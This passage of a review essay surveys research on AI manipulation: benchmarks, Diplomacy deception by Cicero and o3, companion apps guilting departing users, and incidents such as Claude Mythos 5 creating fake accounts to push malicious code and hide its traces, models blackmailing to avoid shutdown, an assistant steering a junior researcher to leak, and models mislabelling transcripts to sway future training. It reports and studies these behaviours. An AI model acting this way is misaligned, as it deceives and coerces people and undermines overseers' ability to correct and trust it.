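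This comparison was missing from Anthropic's trial with data analysts, in which nobody knew that the agent favoured a side. The comparison suggests that most of the model's influence in these conversations depended on concealment. However, a warning that an adviser is manipulative might also make people ignore sound advice. Smith, Eslami and colleagues themselves note that badly calibrated warnings can make people too sceptical. To find out how much of the 78% came from general distrust, researchers would have to attach the same warnings to an honest adviser.

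The result probably also depends on how subtle the model's manipulation is. In interviews before the main experiment, an early version of the model was often so blatant that the 12 participants recognised the manipulation without help. The researchers then made it subtler so that the interface could reveal manipulation people would otherwise miss.

### Six models in six environments

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers also test models against other software. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, tested six models in 13,590 scenarios across six environments. They scored the models with fixed rules instead of a language model. In the sales environment, for example, a program compared the seller's answers with the product's true specifications.

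The experiments varied three pressures. The framing ranged from forbidding manipulation to permitting it. The incentive was the reward for success or the penalty for lying. The difficulty was how much a model needed to manipulate to succeed. For example, a seller with a defective product faced high difficulty because honest answers would lose the sale.

| Environment | What the score measures | Strongest pressure |
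|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Overstating a private valuation by more than 10% | Incentive |
| Village commons | Keeping tokens instead of contributing to a shared pool | Framing |
| Inbox | Burying emails on a topic that the user should see | Framing |
| Debate | Moving AI jurors at least 10 points towards a false claim | Difficulty |
| Sales | False or misleading answers to a buyer | Difficulty |
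| Committee | Privately overrating a favoured candidate | Difficulty |

Zaman and colleagues attribute the pattern to what a model misrepresents. They say the first three environments are about an agent's commitments and future actions, and the last three are about facts. Models responded mainly to permission and reward in the first group, and to difficulty in the second. The classification is loose in places, since a bargainer who overstates what something is worth to her hasn't promised anything.

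In a bargaining experiment, two agents divide 100 tokens in proportion to the valuations they state. If both say 50, each gets 50 tokens, but if one says 150 and the other says 50, the first gets 75. Agents therefore have an incentive to lie unless there is a penalty. When the penalty was 250 tokens, more than any agent could gain, five of the models almost stopped lying. Llama 3.3 70B, an older Meta model and the only one that didn't reason before answering, barely changed.

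The researchers noticed the pattern in the first five environments, then added the inbox to test it and published their predictions before running it. Framing mattered about six times as much as difficulty in the inbox, as they had predicted. But across all six environments, the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant after allowing for the small number of environments (p = 0.106).

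Averages also hide differences between models. Zaman and colleagues conclude that telling a model its performance counts has little effect, and on average this held for the inbox. But Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 responded to such statements about as strongly as they did to framing. Claude Opus 4.7 buried almost no emails under any instructions, while Llama 3.3 70B buried about a fifth of the relevant ones even when told never to let the topic affect its decisions.

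Zaman and colleagues ranked the six models from most to least manipulative in each of the first five environments and compared every pair of rankings. The average correlation was 0.055, where 1 means that two rankings are identical and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. The model that manipulated most in the debate manipulated least in sales. They infer that models have no stable tendency to manipulate and that a test in one environment is a poor predictor of how manipulative a model will be in another.

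The low correlation may also arise because the scores measure different things. The debate score measures efficacy, because it depends on whether jurors change their minds, while the sales score measures propensity. The committee score comes from ratings that the model gives before any discussion, and an agent that keeps its tokens in the village may not have influenced anybody. The rankings could therefore disagree even if each model had a consistent tendency to manipulate. They also come from runs where the researchers had permitted manipulation, so they may be weak evidence of what the models do unprompted. And with only six models, two unrelated rankings will often correlate substantially by chance, in either direction.

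Despite these objections, a company that wants to know whether a model will mislead its customers still shouldn't rely on the model's score in a bargaining game. It should also try more than one wording of the instructions. Zaman and colleagues used a single wording for each level of pressure, though when they reworded the framing in two environments, its effect changed by no more than 20%. They didn't measure whether the models could detect that they were being tested.

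### A simulated victim and an AI judge

*CogManip*, a benchmark that Yue, Yan and colleagues published in June 2026, covers more ordinary conversations, such as advice about shopping, careers and emotional troubles. The researchers tested 13 models on all 1,000 scenarios. GPT-4o played the user in every four-turn conversation, and another copy of GPT-4o scored the model from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulative strategies, for a maximum total of 150.

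Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 points, significantly above the other nine models. All four were among the most capable models tested. GPT-5.4 was just as capable but scored lower. Yue and colleagues take this as a sign that training can make a strong model less manipulative.

A score of 30 is hard to interpret because the instructions push it upwards at every stage. The tested model received a hidden target and a description of the user's weaknesses. Before each reply, it had to write down how it planned to reach the target, and it was told never to mention the target to the user. Hiding a guiding intention behind a neutral manner is one of the 15 strategies, and was among the three most common. A model that followed its instructions was therefore likely to score points for obeying them.

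The judge's instructions were also strict: a single unnecessary expression of sympathy could count as manipulation if the model had planned it, and the judge should "not give 0 lightly". Such a judge will catch subtle manipulation, but it will also mistake a good deal of ordinary kindness for manipulation.

Yue and colleagues defend the judge by comparing its scores with people's. Fourteen trained annotators scored 1,680 of the conversations. After the researchers adjusted for how harshly each annotator marked, the annotators' scores had a correlation of 0.459 with the judge's. The researchers call this strong evidence of reliability. The correlation does show that the judge and the annotators were responding to some of the same things, but one set of scores accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other.

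The benchmark also measures efficacy, using an index of how well the user kept independent judgement. The index fell steeply as manipulation scores rose, with a correlation of −0.89 across averages for each model and type of scenario. This link is clearer than in Google DeepMind's experiments with real people, which gave mixed results. However, the same judge produced both scores from the same conversation, so it may have lowered the index when it detected a lot of manipulation, whether or not the manipulation worked. The simulated user also had instructions to waver 30% to 60% of the time when the model touched on a weakness, which built some of the effect into the test.

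Two studies suggest that simulated users are a poor substitute for people. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their participants with a language model, the rate of manipulative cues more than doubled. It rose from 30.3% to 64.5% when the model being tested was told to manipulate, and from 8.8% to 22.3% when it had only a hidden goal. They attribute this mainly to differences in how real and simulated participants behave. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), language models tried to predict how far real people's beliefs would move in potentially manipulative conversations. Their predictions correlated with the actual shifts at only about 0.3 to 0.5, and their errors about the size of the shifts were consistently in the same direction.

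Yue and colleagues accept that a simulated user may lack the unpredictable emotions and stubbornness of a real one, but they reply that simulation lets them study emotional blackmail and similar tactics 13,000 times without subjecting anyone to them. This is a strong argument for testing on simulated users first, especially when comparing one model under different instructions, because the user and the judge stay the same. When DeepSeek-V3.2 was told to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, its score for fostering dependence fell by 1.41 points and its score for emotional blackmail by 1.03. When it was told to push for a particular outcome, keep the user talking or make the user more dependent, the scores rose by 0.70 and 0.36 respectively. These changes don't show how a real person would have responded, but a developer could use such a comparison to find a harmful instruction before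 any customer is exposed to its effects.

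## Manipulation by models that were not told to manipulate

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and sometimes a list of tactics. Models have also deceived or pressured people when given other tasks, such as winning a game, keeping someone company or solving a security puzzle.

### Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players command the great powers of Europe before the First World War. They negotiate in private, write down their moves and reveal them all at once. No promise is binding, so a player who needs allies to advance may later gain by deserting them.

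Meta's Cicero (2022) was the first AI system to match strong human players at the full game of Diplomacy, including its negotiations. In 40 anonymous online games, it scored more than twice the human average. Meta described it as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to.

Peter Park and colleagues disputed this description using Meta's own game records. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany on an invasion of the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there, and told Germany when England was convinced.

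The dispute depends partly on how Cicero worked. One component planned its moves, and another wrote messages to match the current plan. One of Cicero's designers argued that it therefore never intentionally betrayed anyone, though it sometimes changed its plans after making a promise. Park and colleagues point out that this doesn't explain the promise to England, because Cicero had already arranged the attack when it made that promise.

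Cicero also predicted how other players would respond to each draft message, and discarded drafts that would leave it worse off, such as a warning to someone it was about to attack. It therefore chose messages for their effect on other players' choices, which is desired-state influence. Sobel's definition counts the withheld warnings as deception, and the promise to England seems to meet Ward and colleagues' definition as well. However, when Wongkamjan and colleagues ran two dozen more games in 2024, they found that Cicero won through better tactics and was worse than the human players at deceiving and persuading.

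Later models needed no special training to deceive in Diplomacy. In 2025, Alex Duffy of the media company Every had 18 general-purpose language models play against each other, and OpenAI's o3 was the most successful. In one game, o3 won Claude Opus 4's support by promising a four-way draw, which the rules didn't allow, and later eliminated Opus. It wrote in its private diary that it had deliberately misled Germany. Such diary entries are more direct evidence of a plan than anything in Cicero's messages, although a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached a decision.

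Diplomacy players expect lies and poker players expect bluffs, so neither system clearly wronged anyone. But the games show that the goal of winning can be enough to make a model deceive.

### Saying goodbye to a companion app

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp studied how these chatbots respond when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a chatbot and then say goodbye. They did this 200 times on each of six popular apps. Two of the researchers then judged whether each reply to the goodbye was emotionally manipulative.

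| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average was 31% with Flourish, a wellness app the researchers included as a contrast, and 37.4% without it. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, or described the chatbot physically holding the user back.

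De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect on people by having 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a chatbot built for the experiment. Participants then said goodbye, received one of six scripted replies, and could leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

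| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Further messages | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to tell the user | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains of getting no answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Asks if the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Claims to exist only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

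People stayed out of curiosity or anger, and the researchers found no sign that they stayed for enjoyment. Of those who sent another message after a manipulative reply, 75% repeated that they were leaving and 43% answered politely.

Replies that hinted at something more to say kept people chatting longest, but did not make them more likely to want to quit the app. A company that relied on complaints and cancellations to detect manipulation would therefore miss the most effective kind. However, participants did rate all five replies as more manipulative than the neutral one.

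The replies meet different definitions of manipulation. A chatbot that claims to exist only for the user is applying pressure, and it deceives her if she believes that it will suffer when she leaves. The promise of one more thing may be true, and she can ignore it without penalty. It could still be manipulation on Noggle's account if she stays against her better judgement, or on Klenk's if the system makes the promise without regard to whether she has any reason to stay.

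An extra 82 seconds is a small harm, and the participants were paid and new to the chatbot. The hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it didn't depend on a close bond. Guilt might work better on someone who has talked to the same chatbot every night for a year.

It is also unclear whether anyone told these chatbots to try to keep users from leaving. Users write many of the characters on these apps, and some may have asked for a possessive partner. The companies behind the apps have a financial motive, since they earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising. Flourish sold no premium extras at the time and never used these tactics, but one app is too little evidence that the business model explains the difference.

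### Ordinary conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a broader problem in 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai. They call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't truly their own, or their actions don't fit their values. To avoid reading private chats, the researchers had a Claude model rate each conversation's risk of producing any of these results, from none to severe.

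The most common severe problem was a risk of distorted beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Disempowerment potential was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%, though that figure includes less severe cases. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

In some conversations, Claude confirmed users' elaborate stories of persecution. In others, it declared someone's partner toxic or narcissistic. Some users repeatedly asked what to write to a person they were attracted to, and seem to have sent Claude's text word for word. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

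These rates don't measure manipulation, because the researchers usually couldn't see what users did afterwards, and someone who asks for a script and gets one hasn't clearly been manipulated. The conversations also don't show that Claude was trying to make anyone dependent on it. Confirming a false story of persecution is deceptive in Sobel's sense, because a more accurate answer was available. Some of the romantic scripts included psychological manipulation tactics, but these targeted the person receiving the messages rather than the user, and that person may not have known that an AI system had written them.

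Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment. If a developer used such ratings as a reward, and the model learned to mislead users in ways they rated highly, this would count as manipulation under Kenton and colleagues' definition. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that Anthropic had trained to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and it sometimes gave the more disempowering answer a higher score.

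In the conversations that users rated, moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know whether the models changed or different people were giving feedback.

### Fake accounts and a real maintainer

The clearest case of an AI agent trying to manipulate a stranger comes from a July 2026 test by AISI, a UK government body. The test measured how well seven models could find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. AISI left the models' internet access on and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks, as was normal in its tests at the time.

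AISI's *Incident Report* describes a run in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 proposed a change containing malicious code to an open-source software project unrelated to the test. The model researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities to press one of them into approving the change. When someone publicly challenged it, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. A maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused it.

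AISI's security staff discovered this when they noticed unusual internet traffic. They reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 actions outside the limits of the test, though not all of these involved deceiving people. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs. AISI found no resulting harm, but called the episode a serious incident in its October follow-up (AISI, 2026). Anthropic called it "a serious failure of alignment", as Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*.

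The model had not been told to deceive anyone, nor specifically forbidden to. The fake accounts were lies, because they presented one agent as several independent people. They also combined trickery with social pressure, so they fit most of the philosophical theories of manipulation. But Ward and colleagues' definition of deception requires the target to believe something false, and the maintainer may never have believed that the accounts belonged to different people. If so, the attempt failed by that definition, and a test that measured only efficacy would have scored it zero.

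During the test, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as though AISI had invented them. Even if it believed this, it was still trying to get someone's approval by deceiving them, and a simulated person can be a target too. The belief matters more for judging how reckless the model was than for deciding whether it attempted manipulation.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined the belief by replaying the incident with a simulated internet. They restarted the model at the point just before it submitted the malicious code, using a summary of its work so far. They added to the summary up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. In separate conversations, they asked the model whether an attack would harm anyone.

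As the evidence accumulated, Mythos 5 increasingly said that an attack would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Of the six other models in the comparison, all except Claude Opus 5.5 also frequently attacked in situations where they said that attacking would harm real people.

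An attack on the software project counted in these replays even if it involved no fake accounts or pressure on the maintainer. The replays still show that a model's answer to a direct question about harm is a poor guide to what it will do in the middle of a long task.

### Simulated workplaces

In Anthropic's blackmail scenarios of 2025, a model with access to a fictional company's email learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him in 96% of runs. Blackmail of this kind is coercion, like the repair shop's threat. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released later that year, made the threat in no runs, but the rate rose to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports the later results.

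Lynch and colleagues also describe a subtler case. Claude Opus 4.5 played Atlas, an assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic, and found evidence that the company was about to exaggerate how safe a new model was. It reported this internally, and the company's leaders replied that they had investigated and were confident in the result. After the launch, it tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. In its private reasoning, it then listed colleagues who might act, including Jenny, a junior researcher it described as "scared but possibly willing".

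Atlas gave Jenny the evidence, warned that the files might soon disappear, and told her that other companies were relying on the false result. It also said it wasn't asking her to be a whistleblower. When she asked for help, it drafted a message to outside researchers that looked like a routine question about methods, and she posted it.

Another AI model played Jenny and was instructed never to suggest a leak. Atlas told her mostly the truth, warned her about the risk to her career and left the decision to her, which resembles rational persuasion. But it also kept returning with new reasons for urgency after she said she was afraid. On Cohen's account, this is an intermediate case. The people who read Jenny's post were more clearly misled, because its wording concealed why she was asking.

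Another of Lynch and colleagues' experiments gives better evidence of intent. They asked models to label whether an AI system in a transcript had followed its operator's instructions. In every transcript the system had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". They told the models that developers would use transcripts with this label to train future models not to behave that way.

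Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of cases. When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that a "compliant" label would discourage refusals, its error rate fell to 16.7%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. The transcripts were the same in both conditions, so the models' errors depended on the labels' consequences. A false label given to bring about a particular consequence is desired-state influence over a future model, and it works by deceiving the developers who rely on the label.

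When the researchers defined the labels more strictly, Mythos Preview's error rate fell to 6.7%, mostly because it declined to give a label. Models from other companies made far fewer errors under the original definition, but the researchers had chosen transcripts about issues that Claude models tend to care about.

At least one comparable incident occurred outside a simulation. A maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used programming library, rejected a code change from an autonomous agent called MJ Rathbun. According to Lynch and colleagues, the agent then published a personal attack on him to coerce him into reversing his decision. The agent pressured him openly, in contrast to Mythos 5's fake accounts.

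### Competing explanations

Models may manipulate because they imitate people. Meta trained Cicero on messages from tens of thousands of human games, and the companion that grabs a user's arm writes in the style of online role-play. Imitation can explain where a model gets its tactics, but it explains less well when the model uses them. For example, Mythos 5 turned to the software project only after its permitted attempts had failed, and the labelling errors mostly disappeared when the consequence changed.

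Another possibility is that training rewarded the behaviour. Experiments with simulated users have shown that training on approval can produce manipulation, and the thumbs-up ratings in Sharma and colleagues' study show that a similar reward exists in real conversations. The companies behind the companion apps have a motive, but there is no public evidence of how they trained their models. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training which favours finishing tasks contributed to Mythos 5's behaviour, but acknowledge that their evidence is indirect because they don't know how Anthropic trained the model.

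AISI attributes the behaviour to persistence, saying that the agent kept looking for a way to complete a hard task and that some of the ways it found involved deceiving people. This is compatible with the explanation based on reward, because a model rewarded for finishing tasks should learn not to give up. In some runs, an error in the instructions also led the model to believe that the intended solution was off limits. The error can't be the whole explanation, because the model acted similarly in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

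Mythos 5 dismissed the evidence that the maintainer was real, and persistence alone doesn't explain this. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 types of bad argument that models gave when asked about this. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, which many human programmers use. Every bad argument favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 gave more of them than any other model tested. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", probably aimed at completing the task.

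None of this fits the labelling experiment or Atlas well. In those cases, the models weren't trying to finish their assigned task but seem to have been protecting something they treated as morally important. Training a model to be less persistent therefore might not stop this kind of manipulation.

Finally, the behaviour may be a product of artificial tests. This is a serious objection to the evidence from simulated workplaces, because Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios in which models would misbehave. It is a weaker objection to the evidence from companion apps and Claude.ai, which are real products, although GPT-4o played the users in the study of farewells. The maintainer incident falls in between, because the target was real but models in security tests often have good reason to think everything around them is simulated.

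Artificial conditions can also make models look safer than they are. Järviniemi and colleagues ran 100 new simulated scenarios in which a model could attack an outside party. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, while three later Claude models did so in 1% or fewer. However, the later models were much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, a possibility Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs. The researchers therefore can't say how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

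They recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model describes its surroundings as simulated. The July incident supports this advice, since Mythos 5 described a real person as simulated.
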